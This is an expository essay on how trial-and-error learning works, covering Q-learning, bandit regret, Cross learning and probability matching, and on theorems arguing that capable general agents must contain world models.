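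Crows and octopuses are better evidence than humans of how readily intelligence evolves, because humans could have existed without them. Their abilities suggest that complex learning evolves fairly readily once an animal has nerve cells. They don't suggest that nerve cells were likely to evolve, because crows and octopuses inherited them from an ancestor they share with humans.

The same problem affects the choice of humans as the main example. People who wonder how minds work belong to a species that reasons about plans, so their most familiar example would be a planner even if most capable minds elsewhere were not. Machines that learn by trial and error don't descend from the same worm-like ancestor, although their designers often borrow ideas from brains.

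## Learning by trial and error

Many of the ideas that designers borrowed from brains start from the old observation that animals repeat whatever brought them a reward. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when a cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked, and over repeated trials they escaped sooner. Thorndike explained this by the law of effect. Under this law, satisfaction just after a response strengthens the connection between the situation and that response, which makes the response more likely in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection. In the 1911 wording, which *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces, greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more.

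Thorndike's law of effect doesn't mention beliefs. Hearst explains that Thorndike's cats never came to expect anything, and only came to feel like making a certain response in a certain place. In a text republished by Classics in the History of Psychology, Thorndike argued that this law and one other explain all learning. If that were right, a mind could learn to choose well without representing probabilities or values.

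### Q-learning

The law of effect is easiest to apply when the reward comes immediately. If a cat must pull a loop and then press a lever, the food comes right after the lever press, and it isn't obvious what should strengthen the habit of pulling the loop. Christopher Watkins proposed a solution called Q-learning in 1989, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that it works under certain conditions.

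The learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, where a state is a situation that the learner can tell apart from others. The number estimates how much reward will follow in total if the learner takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor for each step of delay. Each experience changes one number:

1. The learner notes its state and takes an action. Suppose the table gives this action a value of 2.
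2. It receives a reward, here 1, and finds itself in a new state.
3. It looks up the actions available in the new state and takes the highest value, here 5.
4. It multiplies that value by the discount, here 0.9, and adds the reward. The result, 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, is its new evidence about what the action was worth.
5. It moves the old value part of the way towards this figure. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35.

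In symbols, with α for the step size and γ for the discount,

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value).

The best next value solves the cat's problem. Suppose food worth 10 lies three steps away, all values start at zero, and the step size is 1. The first successful run gives the last step a value of 10. The second run gives the step before it a value of 9, a tenth less, and the third gives the first step 8.1, even though that step never produced food itself.

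A learner with correct action values maximises expected utility by choosing the action with the highest value, where utility is discounted reward. It does this using only averages of past outcomes, without storing probabilities or a model of its environment.

### When the values come out right

Watkins and Dayan proved that the values converge to the correct ones, with probability 1, under these conditions:

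- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards have a limit on their size.
- The chances of each next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action.
- The table has a separate entry for every action in every state.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares don't. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies.

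The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one of the learner's experiences, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To find out what an action leads to, a player searches down the stack for a card with the same state and action, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom receives the learner's starting value for that action and stops. In the worked example, the newest card gives 5.5 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the older cards are worth 2, so the average is 2.35. The learner's values are always exactly right for this game, and the game becomes more like the real world as the stack grows.

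When a condition fails, the learner can fail in a matching way. If the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they shrink too quickly, and the starting guess keeps 29 percent of the weight forever. If the step size stays at 0.1, the value of a lever that pays 1 coin half the time never settles, and typically sits about 0.11 away from the correct 0.5. (A fixed step is still useful if payoffs change, because old results fade.)

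A learner that stops experimenting can do much worse. Suppose one lever pays out 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and a learner tries each once, then always pulls the one with the better average so far. In one case out of five, the worse lever pays on its first try and the better one doesn't. The learner then never pulls the better lever again, because that lever's average stays at zero while the worse lever's average always stays above zero.

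Learners also have trouble when states differ in ways they can't observe. If two rooms look identical but the food is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a learner with one entry for both rooms can only average its results across them.

Modern systems most often break the condition that values be stored in a table. A table for chess would need more than 10⁴⁰ rows, so programmers use a neural network to estimate the values. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. Google DeepMind nonetheless used a version with a neural network to play Atari video games at the level of expert humans, so the conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary.

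The guarantee also fails when several learners interact, because each one's environment changes as the others learn. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, describe each learner as pursuing a moving target. More experience may not help. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyzes a game in which two hunters choose between hare and stag. Hunting hare gives a payoff of 3 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag gives 4 if both do it and 1 to a hunter who does it alone. The hunters take turns to reconsider, and usually choose the option with the higher payoff given the partner's current choice, with occasional mistakes. Although both would be better off hunting stag, the pair spends more than 99.9 percent of its time hunting hare when mistakes are rare, because hare is the safer choice if the partner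 makes a mistake.

### The price of finding out

The convergence theorem concerns where a learner ends up and puts no limit on its losses along the way. Some loss is unavoidable, because a learner can't find out which lever is better without sometimes pulling the worse one.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how much. They measured regret, which here means the rewards a learner misses, on average, compared with always pulling the best lever. For two levers that pay out with probabilities p and q, where q is higher, regret after a very large number n of tries is at least about

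(q − p) / I × ln n, where I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity I measures how much evidence an average pull of the worse lever gives against the possibility that this lever yields a reward with probability q. For reward probabilities of 50 and 60 percent, I is only 0.0204. Over 10,000 tries, the formula gives about 451 pulls of the worse lever. Each loses a tenth of a reward on average, so the learner loses about 45 rewards in total. A learner that tossed a coin for each try would lose 500. Because the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of tries, it would reach only about 90 rewards after 100 million tries.

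The logarithm arises because the learner can't rule out that the lever that seems to pay 50 percent might really pay slightly more than 60 and have had a run of bad luck. After m pulls, the chance of such a run is roughly e to the power of −mI. If the lever really is better, a learner that gives up on it too soon will lose a little on almost every later try. With 10,000 tries ahead, the learner should keep checking until the chance of this mistake is down to around 1 in 10,000, which takes about 451 pulls.

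The bound applies only to learners whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of n for every pair of payoffs. Without this condition the bound would fail, because a learner that always pulls the left lever has no regret if that lever is better. A learner can also beat the bound if it knows in advance what the best lever pays on average. According to *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016), such a learner can keep its total regret below a fixed amount however long it plays.

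The figure of 45 is also a long-run estimate, not a strict minimum for 10,000 tries. Garivier and colleagues showed that regret grows almost in a straight line at first, while the learner can't yet tell the levers apart. In one of their simulations, with six levers that paid between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, a good method's regret stayed below the formula's figure unless the number of tries was enormous. A weaker guarantee holds for any method and any finite number of tries. Over 10,000 tries, every method loses at least 7 rewards on some pair of levers.

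Very different methods reach the Lai and Robbins bound. Their own method tracks a leading lever and an optimistic estimate of what each other lever might pay. It pulls another lever only when that lever's estimate is at least as high as the leader's average. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that a later version, from 1987, also reaches the bound, and gives guarantees for finite numbers of tries. Thompson sampling, the method in the six-lever simulation, uses Bayesian probabilities instead, and pulls each lever with the probability that it is the best. It also reaches the bound for levers that either pay or don't. The bound is therefore a strong instance of the standard claim. It requires a consistently good learner to keep returning to options that look inferior, but not to hold probabilities.

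### Learning as selection

An even simpler learner stores only a probability of choosing each action, with no estimate of the action's value. In Cross learning, a reward moves the probability of the action that earned it part of the way towards 1, in proportion to the reward, and scales the other probabilities down. Without a reward, the probabilities stay the same. This is close to the law of effect, but leaves out the part where discomfort makes an action less likely.

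Suppose such a learner pulls the two levers equally often, with a step size of 0.1. A payout from the better lever raises its probability from 50 to 55 percent, and a payout from the worse lever lowers it to 45. Payouts from the better lever occur on 30 percent of tries and payouts from the worse one on 25 percent, so the average change is a rise of 0.25 percentage points. In general,

average change in xᵢ = α × xᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

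where xᵢ is the probability of action i, rᵢ its average reward and r̄ the average over all the learner's choices. With fitness in place of reward, this is the continuous form of the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, gave conditions under which the match becomes exact as the steps become very small and very numerous. An individual learner's random path then follows the smooth path of an evolving population.

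Garrido-Merchán points out that the theorem covers only a fixed, finite stretch of time. This restriction matters because a learner with a fixed step size can get stuck. In the long run, the replicator equation always converges on the better lever, but a learner with a step size of 0.1 has about a 14 percent chance of settling permanently on the worse one after some early luck. A step size of 0.001 removes that danger but makes learning so slow that the learner loses about 380 rewards over 10,000 tries. With a step size of 0.01 it loses about 70, which is reasonably close to 45. However, the best step size depends on how far apart the levers are, which isn't known in advance.

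Biologists would recognise the first problem as drift, and this kind of learning resembles selection in other ways too. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner stops changing once an action's probability reaches 0 or 1, just as selection can't bring back an extinct type. Exploration acts like mutation. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a model of Q-learning with random exploration in which the equation has a selection term and a term that pushes all the probabilities towards equality. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to games in which the players' actions change their surroundings.

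Learners also fail in the same ways as selection. Bloembergen and colleagues show that when two Cross learners play each other with the payoffs from the earlier example of cooperators and cheats, both end up cheating, for the same reason that cheats took over the population.

All this supports treating evolution and individual learning as the same kind of process in a limited sense. Both increase whatever does better than average, using only overall results and no foresight. They differ in what counts as doing better. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy, because they learn from a reward that evolution built into them rather than from fitness itself.

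Suchow and colleagues apply the comparison to ideas as well as actions. In one puzzle, people look for a word that goes with "surprise", "line" and "birthday" (the answer is "party"). A simple search program wanders through a network of associated words, proposing a new word at each step and keeping or dropping it depending on how well it fits. The program's wrong guesses along the way had many of the same patterns as people's.

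Cross learning resembles Bayes' rule less than their shared equation suggests, because a Cross learner's probabilities are its tendencies to choose each option, not degrees of belief. A Bayesian who was 80 percent sure that one lever was better, and had only one pull left, would pull that lever rather than choose it with 80 percent probability.

### Matching

People and other animals sometimes seem to run such lotteries. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. If the left light comes on at random 70 percent of the time, the best policy is to guess left every time, which succeeds 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 percent of trials. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it lowers the success rate to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent.

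A small change to the Cross learner's rule produces this result. Suppose the learner moves its probability of guessing left a tenth of the way towards 1 whenever the left light comes on, and a tenth of the way towards 0 whenever the right one does. That probability will then hover around 0.7. The learner has estimated the chance of the left light correctly, but it uses the estimate as its probability of guessing left. In their working paper, Börgers and Sarin likewise found that a probability-matching effect appears alongside the replicator equation when their conditions fail.

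People can learn to stop matching. David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2002 that large proportions of participants came to choose the better option consistently when given substantial payments, regular feedback and long training. Some matching may also come from looking for patterns. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found in 2008 that people who matched when the sequence was random were more likely to discover a pattern when there was one. Matching the odds can be the best policy for a desert plant whose seeds all face the same weather, because growth multiplies from year to year, whereas a person's correct guesses only add up.

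Richard Herrnstein's matching law, from experiments with pigeons published in 1961, holds that the share of pecks a pigeon gives to a key equals the share of its food that it gets from that key. If each peck has a fixed chance of producing food, pecking only at the better key satisfies the law and is optimal. In Herrnstein's experiments, food instead became available at each key after unpredictable intervals and stayed available until the bird next pecked that key. It was therefore worth checking the poorer key now and then, and matching came close to the best policy.

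Matching is not optimal when a bird has one key of each kind. Suppose the bird pecks about 60 times a minute and switches between the keys at random. Key A gives food on one peck in 30. Key B gets a new piece of food on average a minute after the bird collected the last one, and holds it until the bird pecks that key.

| | Pecks at key B | Food from A per minute | Food from B per minute | Total |
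|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 48% | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Best random split | 7% | 1.85 | 0.82 | 2.67 |

The matching bird gets no more food than it would by ignoring key B. When Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave pigeons a mixture like this in 1979, the birds' choices were closer to matching than to the optimum.

A learner that keeps shifting towards whichever key has given more reward per peck will end up matching, because it stops shifting when the two averages are equal. It mistakenly treats every peck at key B as the same action in the same state, though a peck there is worth more the longer the bird has been away. A Q-learner whose states included the time since the last peck at B could learn when a visit is worthwhile. The matching learner therefore loses reward because it doesn't distinguish between these states, not because it learns by reward.

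B. F. Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons seem to show a cruder failure. In 1948 Skinner described hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight developed odd routines, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner thought that food had happened to arrive during some movement and strengthened it, so the next food was more likely to arrive during the same movement. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and doubted his explanation. Their birds mostly came to peck as feeding time approached, which looks more like an inborn response to expected food than an accident of timing.

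Whatever explains the pigeons' behavior, a Cross learner would become superstitious. If every action brings the same reward, the learner's probabilities of choosing each action drift at random until it settles on one. If four actions start out equally likely, each has a one in four chance of being the one it settles on. The learner loses no reward by settling. The superstition harms it only if the routine takes effort, or if the world later changes and the learner no longer tries anything else.

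### Training a learner

A simple rule can therefore fall short in many ways, but training may also improve the rule. In meta-training, researchers give a neural network with a memory a long series of short tasks and adjust its connections so that it learns faster within each new task. They then fix the connections, so any further learning must happen in the network's memory.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did this with 14 kinds of task simple enough to work out the Bayesian optimum exactly. Ten involved predicting the next observation, four involved choosing between two levers, and each lasted 20 steps. For example, suppose a task uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After three heads in four tosses, Bayes' rule gives a 4 in 6 chance of heads on the next toss. The researchers didn't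 program such formulas into the networks, but the networks learned to behave almost exactly like the Bayesian optimum on every kind of task.

This happens because Mikulik and colleagues used the logarithmic score for the prediction tasks, and the Bayesian forecast has the best average logarithmic score over the training tasks. The mix of training tasks serves as the prior.

The researchers also compared the networks' memory states with those of an ideal learner. For each kind of task, they looked for a translation from the network's states to the ideal learner's, such that the translated states produced the same outputs. They found good translations in this direction, but not always in the other, probably because the network can keep details that the ideal learner ignores. An ideal predictor of coin tosses needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, but a network can have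 different memory states for heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads, and nothing in the training penalises the extra detail. In the lever tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated fairly well, probably because they record nearly everything that has happened. A good match between memory states is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the match in outputs matters more.

This is some of the best evidence for the convergence claim, because the ten networks trained separately on each task all approached the same ideal from different starting points. But the tasks were tiny, and Mikulik and colleagues say the result depends on whether the network can represent the optimum and whether training reaches it. It also depends on what behaviour the training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the training procedure and produced agents whose choices were sensitive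 to risk and changed when they detected that they lacked knowledge, as people's choices do with Ellsberg's urns.

### A learning rule found by machine

People designed the rule that trained those networks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) treated it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the values in Q-learning. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) reported that a machine had found a rule that beat the human-designed ones on the standard set of 57 Atari games.

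Their system has two levels. At the first, many agents play games, each with its own network that chooses actions and makes predictions. At the second, another network, the learning rule, takes an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets the targets that the agent's choices and predictions should move towards. Training adjusts the learning rule so that agents following its targets earn more reward.

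*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an Atari score of 13.86 for the rule. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on the usual scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it, including NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. A version developed on a wider range of games did even better.

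The discovered rule has the same outline as Q-learning. An agent predicts, acts, receives a reward and moves its predictions towards a target. The targets also depend on predictions about later situations, as the 5 in the worked update did. The main difference is what the agent predicts. Q-learning defines each number in advance as the total reward to come. Oh and colleagues assigned no meaning to some of the predictions, and found that these came to carry information about large rewards in the near future and about how undecided the agent would soon be in its choices.

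The similarities are only modest evidence that good learning rules must share a structure. The designers gave each agent an ordinary estimate of action values, so the search didn't discover that part. They did not tell it to build targets for the new predictions from later predictions, so this is the better example of a machine rediscovering Watkins's idea. However, the target-setting network had access to those later predictions from the start.

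## Pursuing many goals: when competence requires a model of the world

A Q-learner that has mastered a maze has learned the value of each turn, but only for the reward it trained on. If someone moves the food to another room, the old values are wrong and it has to learn again. A learner that had recorded where each turn leads could work out the new route at once. An agent that can pursue many different goals therefore seems to need a world model, and researchers have tried to prove this with several selection theorems.

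### The good regulator

The best-known early attempt to show that competence requires a model concerns regulators, which act to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Examples include an airport control tower and a hunter who must hit a pheasant whatever angle it flies from. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a good regulator must make a model of the system it regulates. They added that a brain that regulates well for survival must therefore learn by forming models of its environment.

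Their proof measures success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator has the most predictable results. Suppose a room ends up warm on 70 percent of days and cool on the rest. On windy days the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to close a vent, which leaves the room warm, or open it, which leaves the room cool. If it always closed the vent on windy days, the room would be warm even more often and the entropy would fall. The best regulator therefore never chooses at random between actions that have different results in the same situation. If two actions have the same result, always using the same one leaves the entropy unchanged. So the simplest of the best regulators takes one fixed action in each state of the system.

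In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator counts as a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states, but that function can be trivial. A caretaker who keeps the windows shut in all weathers counts as a model of the weather if shut windows are always best. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer anything. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

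Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that internal models are necessary, because its definition of a model covers systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues tried a different definition in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). According to the summary in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), their theorem shows that an outside observer can interpret any agent that regulates successfully as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, as with the thermometer that counted as Bayesian. The beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain agents that seem to manage without a model.

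### What a memory has to keep

A better theorem needs a reason for the regulator to keep information about the world. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) provides one by having the regulator learn information before it has to use it.

Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning, writes a short note and then forgets the reading. In the afternoon a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price nobody could have predicted. The best policy is to buy the ticket if the probability of rain is higher than the price. If the note used the same word for a 60 percent chance and an 80 percent chance, the person would make a mistake in one of the two cases whenever the price was 70 cents. Since any price is possible, the note has to distinguish every probability of rain. But different readings that give the same probability can share a note. The shortest adequate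 note therefore records only the Bayesian probability of rain given the reading.

Wentworth proves that the regulator's memory must be equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store what it learned at the start.
- It stores as little as it can while still making the best decisions.
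- The later information can pose so many different problems that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

The memory must contain the probabilities mainly because the later problems vary. If the ticket always cost 50 cents, the note would only need to contain "buy" or "don't buy". Real minds may store more than the minimum, and the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained kept details that an ideal learner would have dropped. Such a memory must still contain the probabilities, but it may contain much else.

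Wentworth also measured success by expected utility instead of low entropy. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* showed why this might matter by describing a regulator that makes the streets perfectly predictable by leaving them full of rubbish. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had only meant "good" in the sense of keeping things regular.

### Cruise control and Brooks's robots

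Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a lasting disturbance must contain something that could generate the same disturbance. Suppose a car's cruise control adds 2 units of thrust for every kilometre per hour the car is below the set speed. On a hill that takes 10 extra units to climb, the car settles at 5 kilometres per hour below the set speed, because the extra thrust lasts only as long as the shortfall. A controller that also responds to a running total of past shortfalls will keep increasing the thrust until the car is back at the set speed. The running total then matches the pull of the hill. Thobani's objection applies here too, since a running total is a very minimal model.

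The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, summarise it as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a wall doesn't need a stored picture of it, and on this view all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues think progress in AI has largely supported Brooks's view, because agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. They asked whether such agents must still learn a model to become fully general.

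### Making an agent commit itself

The agent in their proof lives in a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always knows which state it is in. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also be a choice between several sequences, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

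The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 0.1, it must succeed at least 72 percent of the time at a goal that the best agent would achieve 80 percent of the time.

To find out which outcomes such an agent treats as likely, an observer can set it a special kind of either-or goal. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability p. The observer asks it to do one of the following:

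- turn left, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most 24 times;
- turn right, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than 24 times.

The robot controls which way it turns but not how often the door opens, so it should pick the more likely result. Its first move reveals which result it treats as more likely. The observer then repeats the question with thresholds other than 24. A competent robot turns right at low thresholds and left at high ones, switching near the typical number of openings. Dividing that number by 50 gives an estimate of p.

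If p is 0.5, the chance of more than 24 openings is 56 percent and the chance of 24 or fewer is 44 percent. A robot that turned left would have at most 80 percent of the best possible chance of success. That is too low for a failure rate of 0.1, so the robot must turn right. For the same reason, it must turn left when the threshold is 25. An observer who knows the robot's failure rate and sees it switch from right to left between thresholds of 24 and 25 can conclude that p is between about 0.485 and 0.515.

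Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error of such estimates for every agent that meets their conditions:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the maximum depth. Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, because each push adds two steps (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the opening turn adds one. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This is looser than the range for the door because the proof relies on a cruder inequality that holds for all values of p, n and δ.

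Halving the limit requires goals about four times as deep. Even agents that usually fail must know a lot if their goals are deep enough. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 still has a limit of about 0.071. But agents can be ignorant of rare events. If the door opens on 1 percent of pushes, the chance that it never opens in 50 pushes is about 60 percent, so in these tests a perfect robot would make the same choices as one that assumed the door was locked.

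Brooks's slogan fails in this case because the robot must turn left or right before it can observe how often the door opens. If it could push the door a few hundred times before choosing, it would need only a tally of the results rather than earlier knowledge of the door, but that tally would itself be a small model.

### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They used simpler goals that offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the door opens on 80 percent of pushes. Seven openings in a row (21 percent) are then slightly more likely than a single failure (20 percent), while eight in a row (17 percent) are less likely. If a perfect agent prefers seven openings to one failure, but one failure to eight openings,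 the door's chance of opening must be between about 0.797 and 0.812. Cifuentes (2026) later proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that two-way choices like these are enough to estimate such probabilities, and that the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Raising the depth to 600 reduced these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves.

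The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because they did well on average. It used only the agents' choices, but the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

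### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent needs no such model if it must achieve all its goals immediately after its first action. Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and its only goal is to open it at once. It has to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. If they are equally likely to work, both choices are best, whether the door opens 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices in pursuit of immediate goals don't limit what any particular probability could be.

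This result helps explain why the good regulator theorem proved so little. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a trivial or constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

### Causes and might-have-beens

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what.

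Suppose starting a machine usually makes a pump run and a valve open together. To achieve goals with the machine as it is, an agent only needs to know how often these results occur together. But if somebody jams the valve shut, the agent needs to know whether the valve drives the pump or the pump drives the valve to predict whether the pump will still run. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones.

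Nayebi notes that both theorems guarantee that an agent knows what its actions will do, but not that it knows what would have happened if it had acted differently. For example, suppose a box tosses a hidden coin whenever the agent presses its red or blue button. In one design, a lamp lights on heads, whichever button the agent pressed. In another, the lamp lights on heads after red and on tails after blue. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both designs, so the agent can succeed equally well without knowing which box it has. But if pressing red has just lit the lamp, pressing blue would also have lit it in the first design but not in the second.

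### Chance, averages and hidden rooms

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random, stays within its maximum failure rate on every goal used in the proof, and sees the full state of the world. Real agents rarely meet all three conditions.

Keeping to one failure rate on every goal is especially hard. If an agent does one step 99 percent as well as possible, and a goal requires that step 100 times, its chance of success is only 37 percent of the best possible. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect, deterministic agent that responds only to its goal and current state can keep a single failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth. They suggest checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since it may succeed while being quite wrong about parts of the world it never uses. Their main procedure compares the agent's choices with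 the true probability of a transition, so it works only where that probability is already known.

Nayebi instead requires good performance only on average, and allows agents to choose at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 percent of the time, and an agent picks the worse side with probability w. Its success rate falls short of the best possible by a fraction 0.75w, so an agent that falls 5 percent short picks the worse side one time in 15. But if the better side wins only 51 percent of the time, an agent that always picks the worse side falls only about 4 percent short. We can therefore infer a lot about what an agent knows from its average score when the odds are lopsided, but little when they are nearly even.

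Cifuentes also covers agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chose its first move in every either-or goal by coin toss, and then carried out that choice perfectly, would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would give no information about the door.

When an agent can't see the full state of the world, it may need a memory. Q-learning had trouble with two rooms that look identical but call for different actions. Suppose a lever opens the door 80 percent of the time in one room and 20 percent in the other, and the agent must bet on whether the door will open. If its memory doesn't record which room it is in, it will bet on "open" with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the agent will win 50 percent of its bets on average across the two rooms, which is 37.5 percent below the best possible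 rate of 80 percent. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with a small enough average shortfall must remember the differences that would reverse its bets.

However, an agent only has to make distinctions that affect its score on the tests. If it only bets on whether the door is more likely to open than not, it does not need to distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent one. Nayebi recovers the exact figure by having the agent choose between the door and lotteries with many different known chances, which work like the bookmaker's varying prices. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests and store no surplus detail must also end up with equivalent memories, which supports the convergence claim only for agents that meet those conditions.

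Nayebi also argues that an agent must have modularity and internal states somewhat like emotions to do well on suitable tests. The proofs support weaker conclusions than these terms suggest. For instance, the modularity result shows that an agent tested on several separate kinds of task must remember what each kind requires, but a memory with no separate parts could do that too.

Cifuentes extends the recovery of world models to hidden states. Oddly, even an agent that sees the same thing everywhere must then know the world's probabilities to do well. This is because the goals refer to the real state of the world, which the agent never sees, and have no deadline. After its first move, such an agent can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door 50 times, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only what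 it observes need not know the underlying world at all, and that the result might fail if delays were penalized.

### Success instead of axioms

Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs from its consistent preferences, but those beliefs need not be true. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes instead that the agent succeeds, and derives probabilities close to the true ones. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be mistaken, the same method recovers that model.

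The theorem doesn't require the agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, either. The agent's goals come from outside, so its preferences among them could be circular, or it could have none. The proofs therefore support the claim that the agent needs something like accurate probabilities, but not that it needs a utility function.

The theorems also assume wide competence without showing how an agent could acquire it. A Q-learner with one reward, or a slime mould choosing between patches of oatmeal, doesn't contradict them, because neither has to pursue whatever goal somebody names. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals that had to solve either-or tasks at the first attempt, because mistakes were deadly, would have needed world models even without complicated social lives. Octopuses, which are mostly solitary, fit that suggestion. But the theorem applies only if such animals succeeded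 at a wide enough range of tasks, and many animals survive by doing a few things well.

A sceptic could add that the goals in the proof are just questions about probability. Few real tasks involve making a door open at most 24 times out of 50, and an agent that gets every threshold right unsurprisingly knows how often the door opens. This is a fair objection to treating the error limit as a fact about ordinary competence. It is a weaker objection to the general idea, because many ordinary decisions, such as whether to repair a machine or look for an engineer, also depend on comparing how likely plans with several steps are to succeed.

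The largest gap is between having a model and using one. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With 50 thresholds for each, a table of 100,000 first moves would cover every either-or question about 50 attempts. A machine could pass all the tests by looking up its first move and following fixed directions to the right state. An observer could work out the world's probabilities from the table, though the machine would never calculate any.

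A table for every possible goal would be far too large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. But as with Blockhead, limited memory is only a practical reason to calculate instead of using a table, and the theorem doesn't require calculation.

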